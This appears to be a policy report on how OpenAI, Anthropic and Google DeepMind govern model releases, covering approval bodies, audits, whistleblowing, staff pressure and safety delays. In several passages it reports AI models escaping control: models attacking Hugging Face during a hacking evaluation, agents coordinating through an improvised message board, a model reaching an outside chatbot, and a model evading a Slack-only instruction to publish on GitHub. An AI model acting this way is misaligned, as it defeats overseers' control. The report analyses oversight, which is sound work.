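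The guidelines cover technical safeguards, how people run the training, and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Because the guidelines concern training, staff would have to make the argument long before anyone proposes a release, and they can use evidence from smaller experiments to support it. In August 2026, while its largest planned run was on hold, OpenAI used smaller-scale training to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards.

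Calling full rigour an aspiration is honest, but it makes the reviewers' job harder. OpenAI is still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into settled practice, and until it finishes, a reviewer who finds a safety case too weak has no agreed standard to cite. The company could adopt a modest standard now, such as requiring every safety case to name its weakest claim, describe the evidence that would refute it, and include a reply from someone assigned to argue against the release.

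### Anthropic's Risk Reports and Google DeepMind's councils

Anthropic bases its decisions on a periodic Risk Report instead of a separate report for each release. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts assess the risks and write the draft. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report and the feedback, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the development and deployment plans that depend on it.

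Anthropic's executives don't have to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust until they have made their decision. They must then send both bodies the decision, the report and the internal feedback, so directors and trustees can see objections that the executives overruled, though perhaps only after the decision. OpenAI's published rules contain no equally clear promise to pass objections to those above the decision-makers.

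Executives can approve the report themselves unless marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to proceed, in which case the board and the Trust must approve it too. It makes sense to require more scrutiny when a company justifies a danger by pointing to rivals, but the rule also gives executives a reason to argue that the absolute risk is low. If they admit that it is high and rely on their rivals being no safer, they need two more approvals. The policy does not specify who decides whether marginal risk plays a "major" role. Giving that decision to the Trust would fix the problem with few drawbacks.

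Many releases happen between Risk Reports, when the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant deployment decisions. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis of the new model too. For a model that only staff use, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model may pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic must also review the internal deployments it approved since the last one and consider whether those decisions still look reasonable.

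Besides approving deployments, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, oversees its implementation, checks major contracts against it and receives complaints of violations. Combining these jobs gives one person a clear view of the whole system. It also means the officer will sometimes have to judge a process they designed, although complaints about the officer's own conduct can go to a board member.

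Google DeepMind's framework has named three councils as examples of bodies that might approve the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Approving a response is a stronger role on paper than that of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only recommends. But because the framework names the councils only as examples, an outsider cannot tell which of them would rule on a particular model, or whether one could overrule another. The Google Trust & Compliance Council may be more distant from the AI researchers than the other two, but it is still part of the company that sells the model.

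### The three lines of defence

Large companies in banking and other industries often divide responsibility for risk among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. Operating teams build and run the product and manage its risks day to day. Risk specialists set standards for those teams and challenge their judgements. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report directly to the board so that executives cannot easily suppress bad news.

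*Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), by the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett, argues that AI companies should set up such audit teams. Internal auditors would not decide whether to release a model. They might choose a past release and check whether the decision-makers saw all the important test results, whether staff fixed the problems that red-teamers found, and whether the safeguards in the system card were switched on.

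The escape that led OpenAI to pause training in August 2026 shows why someone should check that last point. That July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring models inside the company. Yet it later acknowledged that the monitors that read a model's reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's change of corporate structure. An auditor could have found the gap by comparing a list of active evaluations with a list of monitored ones.

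At OpenAI, the preparedness staff and the Safety Advisory Group act as risk specialists. The group's members are company leaders, so some may also have operational responsibilities that delaying a release would affect. OpenAI also promises to assess its Frontier Governance Framework at least every twelve months and to carry out continuing legal and compliance reviews. Its legal department sets the factors for the assessment and oversees changes to the framework. These checks are useful, but they are run by management on itself, and the framework does not provide for a safety audit team that reports to the board.

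Anthropic comes somewhat closer. Its policy requires regular internal reviews of how staff carry out the policy and, about once a year, a review by a third party. But it does not require the internal reviewers to be independent of the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the outside reviewers check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were right. If an expert warned that a safeguard did not work, and the executives read the warning, dismissed it without good reason and forwarded it to the board, the company would still pass that part of the review.

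Google DeepMind's councils do the specialists' job of challenging a plan and also have the power to approve it. They would need an auditor too, because a committee cannot independently assess its own decisions.

Schuett recognised that internal audit slows work down, that executives can gain influence over it, and that auditors may not know enough to recognise bad practice in a new field. The last problem is particularly serious for AI because there is no established method for proving that a frontier model is safe. Auditors could still check whether staff ran the promised tests and whether the results reached the board, which takes much less scientific knowledge.

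### Who can block a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest formal power of any body discussed here. OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024 and that September, in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), said it would become an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter. OpenAI (2025) described its role as overseeing major model releases. The committee gained firmer backing when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for a set of commitments.

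Under those agreements, directors deciding matters of safety and security must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the company. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release. But OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as matters of "safety and security", so the extent of this power is uncertain.

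The committee has used its authority. Kolter testified in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models", that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. The testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what the executives send it, but does not show which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what had worried its members.

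There are also reasons to doubt the committee's independence. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has dedicated staff, and its members work part-time. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreements required OpenAI to appoint a second such director within a year of the restructuring. Instead, it had added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a significant OpenAI customer.

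Even a director who serves only the nonprofit has some reason to care about the company's value. The nonprofit owns a stake in OpenAI worth close to $200 billion, which it can use for its charitable work, so a delay that lowered the company's value would cost the nonprofit money too. The rule against considering shareholders' interests is meant to address this conflict, but outsiders cannot observe what a director considers when voting.

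The lack of staff may matter more. Suppose three reviewers each miss a serious flaw one time in five. If they investigate independently, all three will miss it 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if all three rely on the same company report and it omits the flaw, they will all miss it however careful they are. A committee with two or three technical experts of its own and direct access to the model would add much more protection than another committee that reads the same report.

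Anthropic's policy requires both the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive to approve a Risk Report, so the officer can refuse approval. But the policy does not set out what happens if they disagree, who can dismiss the officer, or who the officer reports to. An officer whose career depends on the chief executive may find it hard to refuse when a valuable release is waiting for approval. Anthropic could better protect the officer by requiring the Trust's consent for any dismissal.

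The Trust cannot block an ordinary release under the policy. It can request external reviews and influence the board, which gives executives reason to take its concerns seriously, but both work slowly compared with a release decision. No testimony like Kolter's has become public about the Trust or Google DeepMind's councils, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have ever stopped a release or have never needed to. Companies could publish each year how often each body asked for a delay and how often it got one.

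### How the process fails

Testing suffers when a company fixes the launch date first. If the final version of a model arrives a week late and the launch does not move, a planned two weeks of testing becomes one. Frequent releases also leave less time for testing. OpenAI gave its faster pace of deployment as a reason to rely on automated evaluations, checked by occasional deeper studies. This is sensible for minor updates, because a laboratory study can take longer than the gap between models. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then depends on the automated tests to judge when a deeper study is needed. It would be safer to set a minimum testing period that starts when staff receive the final model, and to postpone the launch if the model is late.

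Some evidence arrives only after people start using the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to build new tests. This is a good argument for a period of limited staff use before general release, and for restricting what the model can reach during that period, because the model is still being tested.

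External reviews can also come late. When Anthropic commissions a full external review, it sends the Risk Report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The reviewers may therefore respond more than five weeks after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved the report. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and says it may require this later. Until it does, reviewers' comments may come too late to prevent a bad decision, although they can still embarrass the company.

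In other cases the company receives a warning in time but does not act on it. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking evaluation on June 27, 2026, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI fixed the server and resumed the evaluations three days later, and the models went on to attack Hugging Face. It is not publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier warnings. A company could reduce this danger by requiring someone outside the testing team to approve any restart after an unexplained incident.

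OpenAI reacted faster in September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured network service. Its monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half more hours before anyone stopped it. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the remaining delay is the time people take to give the order, so the company also needs to decide in advance who on duty may give it without asking permission.

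Finally, executives can overrule reviewers who only advise. This arrangement is defensible because someone has to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and a safety group with a veto might become so cautious that executives would fill it with more compliant people. But a company can leave the decision with its executives and still make the reviewers' advice harder to ignore. It could require executives to write down why they disagree, send their reasons to the board committee, and hold the release until the committee has had time to respond.

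## Keeping safety a priority among staff and leaders

Executives who can overrule their safety reviewers are most tempted to do so when nothing has gone wrong for a while, because the losses from a delay are easier to see than any disaster it prevented. Safety teams therefore tend to lose arguments over staff, computers and launch dates at these times, and the company may not notice that safety has slipped until the next emergency.

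Staff can also get used to warning signs, as NASA's did before its space shuttle accidents. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed in May 2026 that AI agents working on separate tasks were communicating through an improvised message board, but did not understand what this meant. After the agents attacked Hugging Face in July, an OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

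### Reserved computing power and staff

A company can protect safety work by reserving resources for it before other teams want them. OpenAI tried this in July 2023, when it created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It pledged to use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then for this work over four years.

The pledge was smaller than it sounded because OpenAI had promised a fixed amount of computing power while its total kept growing. If capacity tripled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 total would equal about 7 percent of the 2024 total and less than 1 percent of the 2026 total. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received even this amount and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI had not published the team's allocation, so outsiders could not have spotted the shortfall.

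The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger resigned over similar concerns, according to a news report carried by techyes.

Under a stronger pledge, the developer would reserve a share of its current capacity, publish each quarter how much was used, and get a board committee's consent before product teams could borrow from it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee the "allocation of sufficient resources" to carry out the policy, but gives no figure.

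### Pay, promotion and leaders' statements

Staff learn what a company values by seeing whom it promotes. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's rules on raising concerns explain how safety work counts towards pay or promotion. OpenAI (2026) excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. Some exclusion like this is necessary, because otherwise raising a concern would protect an employee from any criticism, but it also lets a resentful manager punish someone through a poor review. A company could reduce this risk by having someone outside the team check the ratings of people who recently raised concerns.

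Giving executives bonuses for having few safety incidents encourages people not to report incidents. Bonuses for completing the promised tests and investigating alerts on time would be safer.

Leaders' statements can keep safety on the agenda, but they are easy to make. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, had seven outside experts grade AI companies. The index found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their commercial conduct and positions on legislation, and it called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

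A change in official wording can still matter. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI removed "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business. The company's mission is still to benefit everyone, which arguably requires AI to be safe. But OpenAI's directors must decide safety matters based on that mission alone, so an explicit mention of safety would have given them a stronger justification for delaying a release.

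### Goals that Anthropic grades in public

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals in security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The company hopes that public deadlines will make departments cooperate on work that conflicts with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". All full-time employees can read the unredacted version, so they can compare the public grades with what they see at work. The penalty for falling short is reputational; Williams and Freund report that, by Anthropic's own account, failure would "reflect poorly" on it.

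Anthropic (2026) had reported these results by October 19, 2026:

| Goal | Result |
|---|---|
| Launch ambitious security research projects | Met by April |
| Report internally on how data retention could improve safeguards | Met in March; Anthropic later decided against a follow-up goal |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | Met in July |
| Complete the first phase of the security projects | Postponed from May 15 to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
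| Outperform the bug bounty programme at finding jailbreaks | Met ahead of the January 2027 deadline |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave | Partly met, then retired |

The evidence for the jailbreak goal is unusually specific, so outsiders know what the test was and can argue about whether it was the right one. Anthropic compared an automated system with the best human submission on eight questions, using three generations of its biological weapons filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days each time, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

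Anthropic's decision to postpone the security goal is harder to judge. It moved people to a broader programme of security improvements, which it expected to reduce risk more. It later built prototypes of highly isolated research environments but gave less attention to physical security. Its reasons are plausible, but it publishes only part of its security plans, so outsiders cannot compare the benefits of the work it did with those of the work it postponed.

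The retired goal deserves the most attention. Anthropic had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the Constitution, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. Dropping a redundant check can be sensible, but a check for rare problems usually finds nothing even when it works. To test whether the check was redundant, Anthropic could have planted some bad data and measured whether the existing reviews caught it. Retiring the goal left alignment as the only one of the roadmap's four areas without its own dated goal.

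### Reporting a breach

Anthropic first published its procedure for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy in December 2025. At that time, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about the officer went to Anthropic's president, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The initiative is a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns from inside AI companies.

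Anthropic has since given staff a wider choice. They may complain anonymously or by name, and the possible recipients include the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, keep a record, and protect the person who complained from retaliation.

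The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. This could help directors notice when several people have complained about the same safeguard, even if managers dismissed each complaint. Anthropic must also promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, and it "may" tell the public.

The procedure's main weakness is that it covers only breaches of the policy, which lost one of its most important duties when Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. An employee who thinks that executives have followed every step of the policy but are still about to release a dangerous model has no breach to report.

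OpenAI's policy covers a wider range of concerns but commits the company to less. Staff may raise any good-faith concern that a product could harm customers or society, including concerns about gaps in testing. They can go to the Compliance team or use an anonymous line. Compliance then checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may refer the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

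OpenAI investigates reports of misconduct, which includes intentional violations of its safety policies. It aims to reply to these reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days. A careless breach of the Preparedness Framework may therefore get less scrutiny than a deliberate one, although it could be just as dangerous.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published, but noted that it has no appeal process and no promise of regular reports to the board. OpenAI could easily adopt quarterly updates like Anthropic's, and Anthropic could adopt the broader scope of OpenAI's policy.

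Google DeepMind had not published its own whistleblowing policy as of January 2026. Its staff can use the channels in Google's general code of conduct, which also forbids retaliation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). The institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) describes repeated conflicts between Google's managers and employees who raised ethical or scientific objections. These conflicts make a detailed public procedure more important.

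### Protection in law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some of these promises legal force. It protects employees who report violations of the law or specific, substantial dangers to public health or safety. According to AIWI, companies must offer an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, report to officers and directors every quarter, and remind staff of their rights every year. OpenAI's policy meets the basic requirements but does not mention the monthly updates, quarterly reports or annual notices, though the company may provide them in practice. Staff can also report directly to the state's attorney general.

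European law protects a wider group, including contractors, job applicants and former employees. According to OpenAI's policy, people who go to the press are protected only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. Longterm Wiki (2026) lists further protections under the EU's AI Act from August 2026.

Protection elsewhere in the United States is patchier. A federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers, introduced in May 2025, had not passed by January 2026. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a major financial law, does not protect people from retaliation if they report only inside their company. AIWI notes that 95 percent of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, involved people who had first reported internally. That figure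 overstates the added risk of reporting internally, because most whistleblowers do so first, including 75 percent of those in the SEC's successful cases. The risk is still a good reason to see an independent lawyer before reporting, as AIWI recommends.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

Former employees can often speak more freely than current ones, unless they have signed a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids them from criticizing the company. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign one or lose equity they had already earned. The Information reports that whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate and that OpenAI has since removed the requirement.

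In June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about the dangers of AI. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated" (CryptoSlate, *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*). They wanted anonymous ways to reach boards, regulators and other outside organisations.

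Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, then questioned Altman about OpenAI's protections for whistleblowers. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. The staff campaign and its publicity very probably contributed to these changes.

Anthropic now promises that no non-disparagement clause will prevent current or former staff from raising safety concerns about the company, or from disclosing that the clause exists. Disclosure matters because outsiders might not otherwise know that staff had been silenced. Non-disparagement agreements persist in the industry, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for actively enforcing one.

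### Does staff pressure change releases?

The clearest display of staff power at an AI company went against the people who had raised safety concerns. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, initially attributed to concerns about his leadership and communication with the board, particularly on safety. He returned after a chaotic week in which employees revolted en masse (Fortune, 2025). Many employees may have sincerely believed that the board had acted badly, but they also owned shares in a company that seemed about to collapse.

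There is no public evidence that staff objections alone have stopped a release. The best evidence of an indirect effect comes from OpenAI, which formed its Safety and Security Committee shortly after Sutskever and Leike left. The committee has since formally requested two delays. The timing suggests that the departures helped prompt OpenAI to form the committee, though the company may have had other reasons.

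Staff may also have influenced OpenAI's pause in August 2026. Several senior people had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, who had led work on keeping the company to its mission. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. That is plausible, but OpenAI said it paused because of the danger from Astra's hacking abilities.

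The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 attracted far more signatories than the 2024 letter, with more than 1,200 by its second day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the pacing tools (text reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), but did not ask their employers to delay any model.

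Companies could therefore support the letter without giving up much. OpenAI endorsed its aims, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June, according to Axios. The letter still helped because it let staff at each company see that people at rival companies shared their worries. Google and OpenAI employees stated this purpose in another 2026 letter, on military AI. They wrote that the government's pressure on companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

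In September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*.

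That week, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary slowdown with its rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). But OpenAI did not withdraw Astra, which it had released days earlier. It paused training later that month, after a model in training reached an outside chatbot. So far, staff seem to have had more influence over what leaders say and which procedures they adopt than over particular releases.

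Owning shares can give employees a financial reason not to push for a delay or raise a complaint. An employee with $2 million in shares loses $100,000 if a delay lowers the share price by 5 percent, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both been preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI can also dismiss most of its staff at will, so a complaint could cost them large future payouts, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out.

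Growing secrecy also makes it harder for staff to press for safety. Anthropic relies on employees who read its unredacted Risk Reports to object if the public version leaves out too much. It narrowed that group in July 2026, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Wider access makes leaks more likely, but Anthropic could let staff, rather than management, choose some of the 200 or more readers.

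Finally, the people who object most strongly often leave. Suppose 30 people in a team of 100 would oppose a risky release. If half of them resign and the company replaces them with people who wouldn't oppose it, opposition falls from 30 percent to 15 percent. A public resignation can warn outsiders, but it leaves fewer people inside to argue against the next release. Companies could at least tell the board what reasons safety staff give for leaving.

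### Signs an outsider can watch

Departures of safety staff are easy to see but hard to interpret, because AI researchers change jobs often. Comparing their departure rate with that of the company's other staff is more informative, as is checking how quickly the company fills senior safety posts and whether the replacements have the same authority. A safety lead who used to report to the chief executive and now reports to the head of a product has lost influence, even if the job title is unchanged.

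Anthropic's next deadlines will test whether it is keeping safety a priority. By December 15, 2026, it plans to publish a proposal on placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. By January 1, 2027, it aims to have automated investigations of attacks and comprehensive records of its critical AI development work. Missing one date would mean little, but repeatedly postponing safety work in favour of product work would be a bad sign, as would taking a long time to set a new alignment goal.

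Companies could also publish how many internal safety reports they receive, how many are anonymous, and how many lead to a change. A low number can be a bad sign. If a company with thousands of employees receives no reports during a year of serious incidents, its staff probably don't know about the reporting channel or don't trust it.

The share of people who sign public letters anonymously is a rougher sign of whether staff feel safe raising concerns. Of the first 1,134 people to sign "Pacing the Frontier", 267, or nearly a quarter, withheld their names, according to a copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Some may have wanted only to avoid publicity, but they stayed anonymous on a letter that Anthropic's own chief executive had signed. A higher share on a letter criticising a particular release would suggest that staff fear the consequences of speaking openly.

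## Delaying, limiting or stopping a release

A company with doubts about a model can test it for longer, choose who gets access, leave out features, postpone the launch, stop training, or keep the model off the market for good. OpenAI and Anthropic have used most of these options since 2025, but it is often hard to tell how much of a delay was due to caution and how much to ordinary business reasons.

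### The options in order of cost

More testing makes sense when a company does not yet know whether a model is dangerous or whether its safeguards work, but it protects people only if the company is willing to act on a bad result. It usually costs less than the other options, especially if it fits into the time before a planned launch. Before the general release of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for jailbreaks, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that is about $1.4 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size.

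A limited release suits abilities that help defenders as well as attackers. If security teams get early access to a model that finds software flaws, even by a few months, they can repair many of the flaws before criminals have a similar tool. The protection weakens as more users get access. If 50 organisations have the model and each has an independent 1 percent chance of letting it fall into the wrong hands, the chance that at least one does is roughly 40 percent (1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>).

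A company can serve ordinary customers while withholding a model's most dangerous abilities. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, at first limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. However, harmful and legitimate requests often look alike, and OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks might interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

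Postponing the launch does more harm to the business, because every customer has to wait and some will go to a rival. It is worthwhile when the company knows what is missing and can build it during the delay. It achieves less when nobody has a lasting solution. In June 2026, security experts thought that fixing one kind of jailbreak in an Anthropic model would take weeks of research and that new ones might still appear, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

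Halting training stops a model from becoming more capable while the company improves its safeguards. It can also prevent accidents inside the company, which restrictions on customers cannot do. But researchers have to wait, expensive chips may sit idle, and every later model may be delayed. Companies have therefore halted only some of their training, so readers learn little from an announced "pause" unless the company lists what it has stopped.

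The last option is never to release the model. This is the right choice if the company cannot separate the dangerous abilities from the useful ones and has no prospect of an adequate safeguard. The company gives up the revenue but still faces the dangers of theft and internal use, so it would also need to restrict what staff do with the model or delete the weights. No developer in the cases below announced that it had abandoned a model for good.

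### Four tests of a safety delay

Companies also delay products because the products are unfinished, because the chips to run them are scarce, or because a later launch would attract more attention. Safety is a more flattering explanation than any of these. An outsider can ask four questions to judge how much weight to give a company's claim that it delayed a release for safety.

- Did the company state beforehand what would make it delay? If it names the reason only afterwards, it can choose whichever reason sounds best.
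- Has it published evidence of the danger and of what it did about it? There should be enough detail for an expert to disagree.
- Did the delay cost it anything? Holding back a model that was not ready to sell is free.
- Did it state what would have to be true before it resumed? A company that promises only to wait two weeks can resume with the problem unsolved.

A delay can pass all four tests and still have a commercial motive, because a company may have several reasons for it. Failing the first test doesn't prove bad faith, because nobody can write a rule for every accident. A company that stops work in an emergency deserves some credit even if no rule required it to.

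The table applies the tests to the main cases. "Partly" often means that a company gave a general aim but no measurable standard.

| Case | Dates | Length | Criterion set beforehand | Published evidence | Real cost | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, postponed | July 11 to August 5, 2025 | 25 days | Partly | Yes | Small | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, selected users only | From April 2026; safer public version in June | About two months | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
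| GPT-5.6, selected users only | June 26 to July 9, 2026 | 13 days | No | Partly | Small | No |
| OpenAI's long-running model, staff access suspended | Ended several weeks before July 20, 2026 | Unknown | No | Yes | Small | No |
| OpenAI's frontier training, partly halted | From late July 2026; largest run restarted August 28 | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Anthropic's riskier training, partly halted | Summer 2026; disclosed August 31 | Several weeks | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
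| Astra, development slowed and release delayed | August 7 to September 3, 2026 | 27 days from warning to release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| OpenAI's frontier training, halted again | September 20 to October 1, 2026 | 11 days | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Postponed and limited releases

OpenAI delayed its open-weight model twice in the summer of 2025. The first delay, in June, was an ordinary product delay. Altman moved the launch to later in the summer because researchers had made an unexpected advance. On July 11, days before the new launch date, he postponed it again for more safety tests. He did not say how long the tests would take or what results would allow the release.

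When OpenAI released the model on August 5, it also published a study in which its staff had retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model still did not reach the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework. This was the right test for a model that anyone could retrain, and the short wait was a minor drawback compared with a mistake that OpenAI could never have reversed.

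Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview for longer. In April 2026, the company gave the model, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected institutions so that they could prepare for a wider release, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*. None of Anthropic's published commitments seems to have required this, and the company had dropped its pause commitment two months earlier.

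Evidence of danger also came from outside Anthropic. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, called Mythos the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber". Mythos was also the first model to complete the institute's whole simulated cyberattack course.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos became a permanent division between public and vetted customers. In June, the company released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, to the public and kept the less restricted models for vetted users. ITPro reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Mythos 5.1, launched on September 1, went only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, a group Anthropic had formed around the original Mythos.

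The US Commerce Department then barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and on June 12 Anthropic withdrew both models from all users (*Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners*, The Irish Times, 2026). Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases but objected that officials had acted over a "narrow potential jailbreak", without a transparent process grounded in technical facts. Agencies within the department had tested and approved Fable days before its release. A government that orders a delay should have to meet the same tests as a company, and on Anthropic's account this order failed at least the first two.

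Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, then asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the American government had asked a domestic developer to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI began a limited preview on June 26 and released the model to the public on July 9.

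OpenAI's own rules had not required the restriction. In its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete attack without help, so OpenAI placed it below the Critical threshold. OpenAI did say that uncertainty about the model's abilities justified a phased release, and Fortune (2026) reported that it planned two more weeks of human testing before the public launch. But OpenAI also wrote that government control of access should not become "the long-term default". According to The Information, Altman told staff that he had agreed to the phased release because the government had asked for it.

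The government disputes that it decided when the restriction would end. Officials at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and a source told Axios that the administration had then given OpenAI permission to go ahead. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Without an acknowledged decision-maker, no one has to explain what the two weeks of restriction achieved.

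### Suspending a model that staff already use

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had also suspended, and later restored, its own staff's access to a model that could work on a problem for days. In one test, staff had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The model spent an hour looking for a way around its restrictions, then published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but several outsiders had already seen the method and later used it.

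Before restoring access, OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions for longer and built a monitor that could interrupt it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. This is good evidence that the suspension led to improvements, although OpenAI had not stated in advance a condition for restoring access and has not given the dates.

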